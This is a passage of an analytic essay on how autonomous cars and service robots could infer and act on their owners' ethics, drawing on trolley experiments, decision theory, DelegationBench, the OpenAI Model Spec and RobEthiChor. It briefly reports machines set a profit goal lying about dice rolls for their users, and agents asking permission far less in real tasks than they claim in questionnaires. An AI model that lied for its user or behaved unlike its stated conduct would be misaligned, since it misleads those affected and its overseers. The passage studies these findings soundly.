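A person could give consistent answers about imagined cases and still act differently in a real one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a laboratory version of the trolley problem. Students rated ten imagined dilemmas online. One to two weeks later, each entered a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No shock ever came, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another group of 83 students read a description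 of the scene and said what they would do.

Of the 192 students who faced real mice, 16% left the button alone, compared with 34% of those who only imagined the scene. The ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what the students who imagined the scene said they would do. The ratings did not significantly predict what the students who faced real mice did, but they did predict how much those students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

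Several psychologists criticised the study, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to them. Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a significant link in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this and say that the study had too few participants for that test. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings differently and found a weak link with the real choices, but Bostyn and Roets think their measure was flawed. On average, the students said they were 55% certain that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical didn't change the results.

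The experiment also compared students' ratings of what was morally appropriate with what they did when they had 20 seconds to decide whether to press the button. A student who pressed it may have discovered that she cared more about the five mice than about her principle, or she may have acted against a principle she still holds. An owner's machine should treat these two cases differently, but it couldn't distinguish them from the button press alone.

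A later experiment used people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants decided whether two people working with the researchers would get a real, painful electric shock or a third would get it instead. This time, answers to imagined dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

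Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one explained. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. This is consistent with only a third switching, because if 80% of participants chose a given option each time, about a third would switch even if their two decisions were unrelated.

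Participants who switched for the sake of fairness had not necessarily changed their values. Someone who wants to share out the pain will act differently once one person has suffered. An owner might stop to help a motorist on Monday and drive past another on Tuesday because she has done her share. A car that recorded only her actions would misclassify this as inconsistency, so it needs to take into account what she has done recently as well as her current situation.

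Answers to imagined dilemmas can also predict real choices years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), 301 people chose which of other participants' one-dollar bonuses a cartoon trolley would destroy. Four to five years earlier, they had all answered imagined dilemmas about deaths. Those who had consistently minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to consistently minimise losses, after Dickinson allowed for age, sex and several other differences. Other links between past and present choices were weaker, and some were not significant. The stakes were much lower than in the imagined dilemmas, but some tendency in these people's choices had evidently lasted. Dickinson describes the results of the work with mice, which now includes a 2025 replication, as mixed.

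### Programming a machine instead of acting

An owner who instructs her car at home makes a real choice, but before the situation arises. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that choosing in advance can make people more considerate. Their computerised experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Participants faced choices similar to the prisoner's dilemma, for instance between a driver's own comfort and protecting the environment. People who programmed an autonomous vehicle cooperated more than people who acted as if driving themselves.

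In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect people to be more selfish when acting through a machine. They found the opposite, which they explain by saying that immediate selfish rewards are less noticeable to someone writing a program, leaving more room for wider goals. They also found that past experience affected how people programmed the vehicles, and that the effect extended beyond vehicles.

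If the result holds on real roads, it is another reason to trust what an owner decides ahead of time more than how she drives.

Handing a task to a machine can also make people behave worse. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies of cheating, many using a task in which people earned more by reporting higher dice rolls. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with between 12% and 16% when they left the reporting to a machine and just set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. People asked for more cheating when they could get the machine to lie without telling it exactly what to do.

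These results are compatible. Programming a vehicle distances people from an immediate temptation, while setting a profit goal spares them the discomfort of lying. Distance weakens a feeling in both cases, and the moral effect of that distance depends on whether the feeling encouraged or restrained selfishness.

The wording of the car's questions could therefore change the ethics it learns. An owner given a slider between "save time" and "help others" may set it close to "save time" because nothing on the slider reminds her of people standing in the cold. If the car asked whether it should drive past a man waving on a winter night, she might say no, even though her slider setting would make it do so. The car should at least show her some specific results of a general setting before she confirms it, mainly so that she knows what she is choosing, though this might also make her more generous.

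### Telling a change of mind from noise

Response stability alone can't distinguish a change of mind from noise, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a car asks its owner about the stranded motorist four times before June and four times afterwards, and something happened in June that might have changed her view. The table compares two possible records. If she has no settled view, she gives each answer half the time. If she changed her mind in June from stopping to driving on, 90% of her answers match the view she holds at the time.

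| Answers before June | Answers after June | Probability with no settled view | Probability with a change in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, stop, stop, stop | Drive on, drive on, drive on, drive on | 0.0039 | 0.43 |
| Stop, drive on, stop, drive on | Drive on, stop, drive on, stop | 0.0039 | 0.00007 |

Both records have a response stability of 50%. But the first is about 110 times more probable if she changed her mind, and the second is about 60 times more probable if she had no settled view. The evidence would be weaker if the car had searched the record for a turning point, because even random answers often contain one.

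The difficulty of the case matters too. Under the formula for noisy choices, an owner who values stopping only 0.2 more than driving on will say "drive on" about 45% of the time. If she values stopping 3 more, she will say it less than 5% of the time. A single surprising answer is therefore very weak evidence that her preferences have changed if the case is a close call, but it is a good reason to ask her again if she used to find the case easy.

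Even if a change in the owner's preferences lasts, the car may not be right to follow it. Over the sessions, Keswani and colleagues' most stable participants relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened, because they look the same either way. A designer could test for tiredness by asking a few of the same questions after a long break. If the owner then considers the neglected features again, she was probably tired.

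Asking people for their reasons helps, although they don't always describe their reasoning accurately. At the end of the kidney study, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The more consistent participants gave ratings that matched their choices less well, probably because they listed features they had hardly used. This difference was borderline and didn't appear in the study's other two comparisons of what people said with what they chose.

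The most direct check is to show the owner both answers and ask which one she stands by. She may say the recent one was a slip. If she can't choose, the car should record her as undecided. If she explains that a man she stopped for in June robbed her, the car should ask separately what she wants it to do when it is empty.

### Which version to follow

Following the owner's latest view respects her right to change her mind, and she shouldn't have to justify the change to her car. But her latest answer doesn't always reflect her current view. If she gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a car that acts on her last answer will act on an unusual one 20% of the time.

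Taking the majority of several answers reduces this problem. With the same owner, the majority of three answers differs from her usual one about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%. This works only if the answers are independent, so the car should ask on different days, when a single bad mood can't affect every answer. It also fails when the owner really changes her mind. If she said "stop" ten times last year and has now firmly decided against it, she would have to give her new answer eleven times before it became the majority. Averaging her old and new weights is no better, because an owner who used to care a great deal about punctuality and now cares very little may never have cared about it moderately.

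The car has the most reason to follow the owner's most reflective view, because it follows her on the grounds that the choice is hers, but that view is hard to recognise. Time spent on a question is a poor sign of reflection, since people in the kidney studies took longest when they were wavering. A designer could try to calculate what she would think if she were calm and knew all the facts, but the designer's own opinions could easily influence the result. It is safer for the car to count a view as reflective only when she has compared it with alternatives and said that she stands by it, for example during rehearsal.

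A view an owner gives in advance may conflict with what she thinks later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks her to consent. Years later he does ask, and she has to decide whether he is still the man she made the promise to.

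A car should not normally be in the wife's position. If its owner lands and says she no longer wants it to stop for strangers, it should obey, because it works for her and she is there to decide. She could ask the car to hold her to an earlier commitment for a day or a week, but a permanent lock would let her preferences at one moment override all her later ones.

The owner can't revoke an instruction while she is absent, and what she said in advance is usually the best evidence available. But she gave the instruction without seeing the actual motorist. The students who faced real mice chose differently from those who imagined them, and the imagined choice wasn't obviously wiser. An instruction is therefore more reliable when she has already seen how it works in practice, for instance from the car's reports of earlier encounters, and less reliable if it is several years old and she has never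 reviewed it.

For cases that no instruction covers, the car can use the majority of her separate answers, with more weight on recent ones if the record suggests that she has changed. If the answers are nearly tied, she may have no preference for the car to discover, and asking her a sixth time won't create one. But as Boerstler and colleagues say of the kidney patients, the people affected by a decision can still care about it when the person making it doesn't. If the owner doesn't mind whether her car stops for the man in the cold, his wish that it would is a good enough reason to stop.

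## Acting on an uncertain estimate when nobody can be asked

A tie is easy, because the motorist's own wish can settle it. More often the car has an estimate that leans one way, and it has to act while its owner is unreachable on a plane.

The car has five options. It can act on its estimate, wait (for instance by pulling over while it gathers more information), or keep trying to reach the owner. It can use a fallback, an action the owner or maker chose beforehand for cases where the car has no adequate estimate, such as reporting the breakdown and driving on. Or it can decline to decide and tell the motorist to call someone else, which helps a man stranded in the cold little more than driving past would.

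### The stranded motorist in numbers

Suppose that driving on when the owner would have stopped costs 10, in arbitrary units, and that stopping when she would have driven on costs 4. A correct guess costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that she would stop, driving on has an expected cost of 10*p* and stopping has an expected cost of 4(1 − *p*). Stopping is better when

4(1 − *p*) < 10*p*, that is, when *p* > 4/14, or about 0.29.

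The car should sometimes stop even when its owner would probably have driven on, because failing to stop when she would have is two and a half times as bad as stopping when she wouldn't. She stopped for three of four stranded drivers, which gave an estimated probability of 0.67 that she would stop this time. Stopping therefore has an expected loss of 4 × 0.33, or about 1.3, while driving on has an expected loss of 10 × 0.67, or 6.7, so the car stops.

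The 0.67 is a forecast of what she would do, and it includes the evenings when she would drive past because she was tired. If she regrets those evenings, the car should instead use the probability that she is the helpful type, which was 0.94, and the expected loss from stopping falls to about 0.2. Here the car stops either way. But if she were usually too exhausted to help, the forecast might be 0.25, and a car relying on it would drive past the motorist even though she almost certainly wants to help.

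### What an answer is worth

If the owner could answer, the car would do what she wanted and the expected loss would fall from 1.3 to zero, so asking her is worth at most 1.3. If asking would do more harm than that, perhaps because she is in the middle of an operation or her daughter would have to wait another ten minutes, the car should go ahead without asking. The value of an answer peaks at about 2.9, when the estimate is exactly at the threshold of 0.29, and shrinks towards zero as the estimate approaches certainty in either direction.

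The car might ring her husband instead. Suppose he predicts her wishes correctly 68% of the time, the accuracy that Shalowitz and colleagues found for patients' proxies. If he says she would drive on, the probability that she would stop falls from 0.67 to 0.49, which is still above the threshold, so the car would stop whatever he said. He would have to be right about 84% of the time before his answer could change the decision. He may still deserve a say because the girl at the music school is his daughter too.

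### A middle course

The threshold of 0.29 applies only if the car must either stop or drive on. The car could also report the breakdown as it drives on, which gets the man some help and hardly delays the car. Suppose the loss from this is 3 if the owner would have stopped and 0.5 if she would not. The table compares the three actions when the estimated probability that she would stop is 0.67 and when it is 0.35. The lower estimate allows for the possibility that she helps only when somebody is watching.

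| Action | Cost if she would have stopped | Cost if she would have driven on | Expected cost at 0.67 | Expected cost at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Drive on and report | 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

With these costs, reporting the breakdown is the best choice whenever the estimate lies between about 0.07 and 0.54. Reporting is never exactly what the owner would have wanted, but it is never very wrong. Having that option also makes asking her less valuable. At an estimate of 0.35, her answer would be worth up to 2.6 if the car could only stop or drive on, but only up to 1.4 if it could also report. A maker who cannot improve the car's estimates may do more good by giving it better options for when it is unsure.

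### Where the 10 and the 4 come from

Everything so far depends on two invented numbers, and only their ratio matters in the choice between stopping and driving on. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and if driving past were ten times as bad, it would be 0.09.

The car could get the ratio from its owner by asking how many needless stops she would accept to keep it from wrongly driving past once. She may not have an answer ready, and she may give a different one if the car first describes the man shivering.

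The noisy model also turns her past choices into numerical differences in value. But those differences measure how consistently she chooses, not how much the outcome matters to her. If a woman agonised for months over whether to move her mother into a care home, leaning one way and then the other, such a program would treat the decision as if it hardly mattered to her.

The maker could set one ratio for all its customers, but it might be tempted to include its own legal bills. It is also unclear whose loss the 10 represents. If it is the owner's regret, the figure is small for an owner who would feel little regret, however cold the night. If it is the harm to the motorist, he suffers that harm whether or not she would have stopped, so a car that counts it is no longer following only her ethics.

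These numbers are the weak point of the method, because no amount of driving data can show that they are wrong. At 0.67, stopping remains better than driving on until the penalty for a needless stop exceeds 20, five times the assumed figure. At 0.35, driving on becomes better once the penalty exceeds 5.4. Rough figures are therefore good enough when the car has good evidence of what its owner would want, but when it doesn't, whoever picks the figures largely decides what the car does.

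### When the owner is unsure what is right

The car has so far been uncertain about a fact, namely what its owner would want. She may also be uncertain about ethics. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend a rule for that situation called maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an action on a given moral view is the strength of the reasons that the view provides for doing it. The rule multiplies this figure by the person's credence in the view, meaning her confidence that it is correct, and adds up the results for all the views she takes seriously:

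expected choiceworthiness of *A* = Σ (credence in view *i*) × (choiceworthiness of *A* on view *i*)

Suppose the owner has a credence of 0.3 in the view that everyone must help a stranger in need, and 0.7 in the view that a promise to her daughter comes first. On the first view, driving past scores −10 and stopping scores 0. On the second, driving past scores 0 and stopping scores −4. Weighted by credence, driving past totals −3 and stopping totals −2.8, so the rule favours stopping, although she thinks the view that requires it is probably false. Many people accept this kind of reasoning about ordinary risks, such as when they insure a house that will probably never burn down.

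The best-known objection is that nobody can put the two views on one scale. The first view implies that driving past is worse than stopping, and the second implies the reverse, but neither specifies how to weigh duties to strangers against promises to children. Doubling every number in the second view, so that stopping scores −8, would preserve its ranking of actions and the relative gaps between them. But stopping would then total −5.6, and the rule would favour driving past.

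MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling views that nobody can compare directly, so that each has the same spread of scores across the available options. With only two options, every view then has the same gap between their scores, so the action with more credence behind it wins. In the example, the car drives past. The drawback is that rescaling gives a view on which the choice hardly matters as much influence as one on which it is grave. Other philosophers would have her act on the view she finds most probable, which ignores the stakes. But if every view and its full stakes are counted, a very improbable view can decide the outcome. A credence of one in a thousand in a view that scores driving past at −100,000 contributes −100 to the total, enough to outweigh everything else she believes.

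The objection is less damaging for a car acting on behalf of one person than for moral theory, because the owner can say which mistake she would find harder to live with. Her answer is a fact about her, which is all the car needs, even though it doesn't reveal a true exchange rate between the two views. If she can't give an answer, a formula can't supply it for her.

### Torn owners and unknown owners

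An estimate of 0.5 can mean two things. The car may have no information about an owner who has firm views, or it may have enough to predict that she would be torn. In the first case, a wrong guess could lead to the full loss of 10, and asking her is worth up to 2. In the second case, she finds the two actions about equally acceptable, so either mistake would matter little to her, and a phone call would only leave her facing the same dilemma.

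A machine therefore needs to predict hesitation as well as choices. The language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested did this badly. In one experiment, people and models could choose which of two patients should get a kidney or flip a coin to decide. People sometimes chose the coin flip in nearly every scenario, while the models hardly ever did. The models also rarely chose reworded versions of the option, which said that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that they needed more information.

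Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. After training, the models often chose the coin flip, but more than 60% of their flips were on cases that the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a person who finds a choice close may flip a coin one day and decide on another, but the models still seem to have learned that people sometimes hesitate without learning which cases make them hesitate.

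Later models may be better at judging when to hesitate, and a simpler program might already do better. People hesitate most when the options seem about equally good, so a car that stores how much weight its owner gives each consideration could predict that she would be torn whenever two actions score nearly the same.

### Acts that cannot be undone

A machine that may get a chance to change course has a reason to prefer the action that keeps more options open. Suppose the owner's plane is about to land, and there is an even chance that she will reply within a few minutes. If the car stops and she then tells it to drive on, the loss is 1 instead of 4. The average loss from stopping against her wishes falls to 2.5, and the threshold for stopping falls from 0.29 to 0.2.

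Doing nothing can be as irreversible as acting, though designers often treat uncertainty as a reason for machines to do nothing. Suppose a neighbour who is running from someone comes to the door at two in the morning, while the owner is asleep. The robot can't undo opening the door if somebody is standing behind her, or leaving it shut if the person she is running from catches her. Talking to her through the door while ringing the police keeps both options open for a minute or two, which may be long enough to wake the owner.

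### Unfamiliar situations

Four encounters with stranded drivers give the car some evidence of what its owner would want it to do for a fifth, but almost none of what the owner would want for a child walking alone beside a motorway. The car's program will still produce a probability in the child's case, so the car needs a separate check on whether a new case resembles those it has evidence about. Chaput's energy system had a crude version of this check, in which the user set limits on each answer and anything outside them counted as a new dilemma.

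The car could also calculate the estimate in several reasonable ways and compare the results. If they run from 0.4 to 0.9, stopping is better than driving on at every value in that range, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If they run from 0.1 to 0.8, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the car should use its fallback.

A fallback for unfamiliar cases should be easy to reverse and acceptable to nearly everyone, such as slowing down, keeping the child in view and ringing the emergency services. Unless the owner chose the fallback herself, it will reflect the ethics of the maker or of society at large. The less a car has learned about its owner's ethics, the more it follows other people's, and the maker should tell her this when she buys the car.

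### When software agents ask

Language models that send emails, edit files and buy things for their users already have to choose between acting and asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how they choose in 156 scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that are meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user wants the generated files in a downloads folder cleaned up. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a thumbnail to the bin, where the user could restore it for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the thumbnail permanently.

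Ten models judged every scenario five times. They chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. These figures are rough because about half of the scenario pairs that varied reversibility or stakes also varied something else, such as whether the user lost money.

The way Pochampally phrased the question strongly affected some models. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by between 4.2 points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 points (GPT-OSS-20B). A maker who tidied up the wording of a robot's instructions could therefore change how often it consults its owner, perhaps without noticing, even if her ethical profile stayed the same.

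In a second set-up, the models carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its tasks. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because the two set-ups differed in several ways. In the tasks, for example, the models did not see the proposed action and nobody mentioned permission. Even so, the difference is reason enough not to certify a home robot just because it answers in a questionnaire that it would wake the owner.

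When the user had not requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. Among the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios, the share of votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. A car on its way to a music school has not been told to help strangers, so a model that behaved this way would probably drive past the motorist, even if everything in the owner's profile suggested that she would stop. However, the scenarios concern office work and shopping, and the votes of three students are weak evidence of how much initiative is right.

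The models did far better when they had a written rule. Pochampally gave three of them cases in which a stated policy determined the correct decision, and they got between 97.3% and 100% right. The policies were simpler than most people's ethics, but the contrast is a reason for owners to decide in advance what they want. Agents mostly follow a clear rule, but when they must infer permission they are unreliable in ways their owners can't easily foresee.

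A car that can send its owner only one text before take-off should ask a question she can settle with one word. When a model asked a simple permission question and received a plain yes, it went ahead in 97.5% of cases. When it had asked about timing, the same reply led it to act only a third of the time, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?"

### Rules with "unless" clauses

Written rules need exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to enforce such rules while a robot is running. Its example is a humanoid that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Each of the robot's nine rules has a default action, and most also have one or more "unless" clauses. The mealtime rule covers a patient who can't answer because he is asleep. In the table, each row adds a condition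 to the ones above it.

| Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The patient is not ready to eat | Reminds him |
| He is also asleep | Wakes him gently, and alerts a nurse if this fails within five minutes |
| He is also in REM sleep, when most dreaming occurs | Lets him sleep and informs a nurse |
| He is also at risk of low blood sugar | Alerts a nurse |

The second row combines an attempt to reach the person, a time limit and a fallback, all of which a machine needs when its owner is absent.

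The order of the clauses matters because, under the formal definition, each one applies only if all the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a patient is asleep but not in REM sleep, and is at risk of low blood sugar. The robot wakes him gently and alerts the nurse only if that fails, although the last row suggests that the rule was meant to involve a nurse at once. The robot also monitors glucose through a smartwatch and can raise the alarm by other means, so the patient may be safe. But four experts on such rules reviewed this one and left that gap, so an owner writing rules for her car is likely to leave worse ones.

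A separate program enforces the rules by monitoring the robot's surroundings, working out which clause applies and overriding the robot's plan. De Sanctis and colleagues tested it on 750 random combinations of conditions, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the humanoid. The program selected the prescribed action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The correct answers came from the rules themselves, so the test did not assess whether the rules are good.

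The larger difficulty arises when no rule applies, because De Sanctis and colleagues assume the rules are complete and so count the robot's behaviour as acceptable. They acknowledge that gaps in the rules can let a robot behave unacceptably with nothing to correct it. A home robot with rules about meals, medicines and daytime visitors might have none about a neighbour crying at the door at two in the morning, so it would keep tidying the kitchen instead of responding.

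A catch-all rule could cover many of the cases that the other rules miss. If somebody asks for help and no other rule applies, the robot talks to them, tries to wake the owner, and rings the police if she hasn't responded within two minutes. The robot would still need judgement, rather than rules, to recognise that the crying woman is asking for help.

### Where instructions run out

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can act sensibly in situations their instructions don't address, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. A new section of the Spec covers how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person prefers,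 according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

OpenAI also limits what a model may do with its conclusions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI describes privately deciding what someone "really" wants as a step towards paternalism. A model should consider how the user would respond to overlooked facts or more time to think, and it may raise these points with them. But it should not treat its prediction of their eventual view as "a decision the user has already made".

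The passage describes a user who is there to talk to, so the model can raise a consideration and leave the choice to her. It does not rule out inferring an owner's ethics when she is absent. If the owner is on a plane, the car has to act on some prediction of what she would want, whether it stops or drives on. The warning still applies to how the car treats that prediction. The car should not tell the motorist or the police that the owner has decided to help. Where possible, it should choose an action she can reverse, and it should hand the decision back as soon as she answers.

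Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that users can find out how closely the models follow it only by using them.

### Telling the owner afterwards

KIberblick reports that, under the new Spec, models should also make their errors and risks visible. A car that has acted on a guess should therefore tell its owner what it did, how sure it was and what else it considered. This could fit in a text message, such as "I stopped for a motorist. I was 67% confident you would have. I also considered reporting it and driving on."

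The order in which the owner learns the facts affects her verdict. The philosophers in Pflanzer and colleagues' study judged the same driving more harshly when it led to an accident. An owner who reads that the motorist smashed a window will be inclined to say that the car should never have stopped, though it could not have known this would happen. The car should show her the scene as it appeared at the time and ask what she would have wanted before revealing the outcome.

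Reports also tend to be lopsided. The car records a wasted quarter of an hour when it stops for someone who turns out to be fine, but it usually gets no evidence when it has driven past someone who needed help. After a year of such reports, the owner may conclude that her car stops too often, because she has seen every needless stop and hardly any of the cases where it should have stopped. The car should therefore also report when it drives past someone, promptly and with a picture of the person. If the owner disagrees within the hour, she can still ring the police and ask them to look for that person.

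## When machines with different owners meet

On its way to the music school, the empty car reaches a stretch of road with room for only one vehicle, and another driverless car is coming the other way. Each car may have learned how willing its owner is to let other people go first. Neither can decide alone which goes first, because one of them has to wait.

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for encounters between machines with different owners and reports tests of it on real robots. The idea goes back to a 2023 sketch by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, in which two cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, compete for the parking space nearest a hospital.

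### What each robot stores

In the main example, robots guide passengers in wheelchairs through an airport. The passengers don't own the robots legally, but the robots act for them. Each robot stores its passenger's context, such as the location, flight time and gate. It also stores the passenger's status, a list of conditions like "injured" or "elderly" that are either true or false. Finally, it has an ethical profile, made up of dispositions to give way to certain people. The passenger grades each disposition separately for each context, and a higher grade means more willingness to give way. These are the grades of a passenger called Alice:

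| Give precedence to | At the airport | In hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured people | 3 | 4 |
| People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| People travelling with a pet | 2 | – |
| People with serious medical conditions | – | 3 |

When two robots need the same elevator, each calculates the "ethical impact" of letting either passenger take it:

ethical impact = sum of the grades of all dispositions that the passenger's conditions activate

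A robot uses its own passenger's grades for both people and never sees the other person's profile, so a 5 from Alice doesn't have to mean the same as a 5 from somebody else.

### Who takes the elevator

Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly, and his flight is about to board. The elevator has room for one wheelchair and its robot.

Bob's robot first discloses that he is elderly. On Alice's grades that is worth 2, less than the 3 for her own injury, so her robot refuses and replies that she is injured. Bob's robot also refuses, then adds that he has an emergency because his gate has changed and boarding is close. His claim is now worth 2 + 5 = 7 on Alice's grades, so her robot yields and she waits for the next elevator. In one version of the calculation, Alice is also anxious about flying, which raises her side to 4 but doesn't change the result.

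The robots take turns making offers, and each offer discloses one more condition. A robot yields only if the other passenger's disclosed conditions add up to more than all of its own passenger's conditions, so a tie counts as a refusal. If both run out of conditions, they fall back on a common rule such as first come, first served.

Disclosing one fact at a time protects privacy when the robots agree early. If they fail to agree, each has still disclosed every condition its passenger was willing to share, although both delete the information afterwards.

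The design fits the idea that owners should decide how generous to be with what is theirs. Through her grades, Alice can give away her own place in the queue but can't take Bob's, although giving hers away also makes anyone behind her wait longer.

A problem arises when each owner puts the other's needs first. Suppose Alice is injured and Bob is elderly, and each gives the other's condition a 3 and their own a 2. Whichever robot speaks first gets the elevator, because the other yields at once.

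### Tests on real robots

Memon and colleagues invented ten people and gave them profiles with 17 dispositions and statuses drawn from 27 possible conditions. Two small wheeled robots ran a negotiation for each of the 45 possible pairs of people, four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario. The robots agreed in 140 of the 180 airport runs (78%) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73%). Repeating a negotiation never changed its result, even when the other robot began, so the robots reached agreement for 35 of the 45 pairs in the airport and 33 in the hospital. The result differed between the two scenarios for 16 pairs.

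Every result matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the same profiles. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but not that passengers would be happy with the results. The agreement rate also depends on how generous the researchers made their invented people. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no profiles from real users, and they plan experiments to test whether people accept the system.

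A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 at most. A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 15 metres in 0.67 seconds. Negotiation is therefore quick enough to decide who waits at a narrow stretch of road if the cars detect each other early, but too slow for most collisions.

The researchers then generated much larger profiles at random to see how the time grew. The table shows average times in seconds when the software ran on the robots themselves.

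| Dispositions in the profile | 10% of conditions apply | 50% apply | 100% apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 2.69 | 6.27 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.27 | 11.5 |

The delay depends mainly on how many conditions apply, since each one can add another exchange of messages. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of exchanges, and running the software on a separate computer about halved it. Real users are unlikely to have fifty relevant conditions at once, and the invented people had eight at most.

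*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a single robot that two people want at the same time. The robot alternates between their profiles and makes the offers internally. The robot gave the expected result in all 90 simulated cases, again with invented users. A household robot with two owners could use the same method when one owner wants it to stop a task it is doing for the other.

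### Where the grades and conditions come from

RobEthiChor's users enter their grades in an app, so the system doesn't infer their ethics. Memon and colleagues leave the task of producing better profiles to other methods, such as questionnaires. Their results concern what machines could do with an owner's ethics once they had them, and aren't evidence that a machine can learn what its owner thinks is right.

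The status list also assumes that the person with the need is the person the robot serves. The empty car's owner is on a plane and in no hurry to get through the narrow stretch of road. Any claim to go first would be her daughter's, who may be waiting alone on the pavement. The car would have to describe the daughter's situation instead of its owner's.

### False claims

Bob gets the elevator because his robot reports an emergency. If Bob had invented the emergency, Alice's robot would still have yielded unless it could check the claim. Reichert and colleagues say that a robot can verify some emergencies, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, and can detect other conditions with its sensors. Otherwise, they assume that users cooperate, and they leave deliberate cheating to future work.

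A boarding pass can't confirm that somebody is anxious, but a condition like anxiety can decide the result. Memon and colleagues published two of their test profiles in full, for a different Alice and Bob. In the hospital, this Alice is injured, pregnant, in need of prenatal care, distressed and stressed by crowds. Bob is elderly, injured and distressed, has age-related health problems and is not a native speaker. The table gives the totals if each condition counts towards the disposition it most obviously matches.

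| | Alice's claim, her grades | Bob's claim, her grades | Alice's claim, his grades | Bob's claim, his grades | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice reports crowd stress | 17 | 16 | 14 | 13 | Alice |
| Alice doesn't report it | 14 | 16 | 13 | 13 | Bob |

Bob gave crowd stress a grade of only 1, yet it determines which of them waits. A passenger could get ahead by falsely ticking one more box, or lose her place by leaving a box blank for privacy.

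*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) points out that giving priority to the most urgent user punishes those who always keep to their schedules. This gives them a particular reason to cheat. Without money or some other fair way to compare needs, they would probably exaggerate their urgency.

An owner can also favour himself without lying about his condition. Reichert and colleagues reply that grades apply to everyone alike, so if Bob gives elderly people a high grade, his robot must also give way to other elderly people. But Bob could give a 5 to every condition he has and a 1 to all the others. His robot would then rarely yield to anyone unlike him, and nobody could prove that these weren't his real values.

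### Owners who always wait

A robot that never yields gets its owner through at least as soon as first come, first served would. Sometimes the other robot gives way, and when it doesn't, first come, first served applies anyway.

Suppose some robots never yield and the rest always do. When two of the same kind meet, each has an even chance of going first. If a fifth of robots never yield, their owners go first in 90% of encounters, while owners of robots that always yield go first in 40%. If half never yield, the figures are 75% and 25%. Real profiles would be less extreme, but owners who gave low grades to everybody else's needs would still have the advantage.

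Memon and colleagues intend a robot to give up the elevator when its user's beliefs favour the other person, even though the user then has to wait, so they would reply that yielding is not a defeat. That answer is good if Alice is waiting for someone who needs the elevator more than she does, but less convincing if she keeps waiting for people who would never wait for her. Her robot can't tell these people apart because it never sees their profiles.

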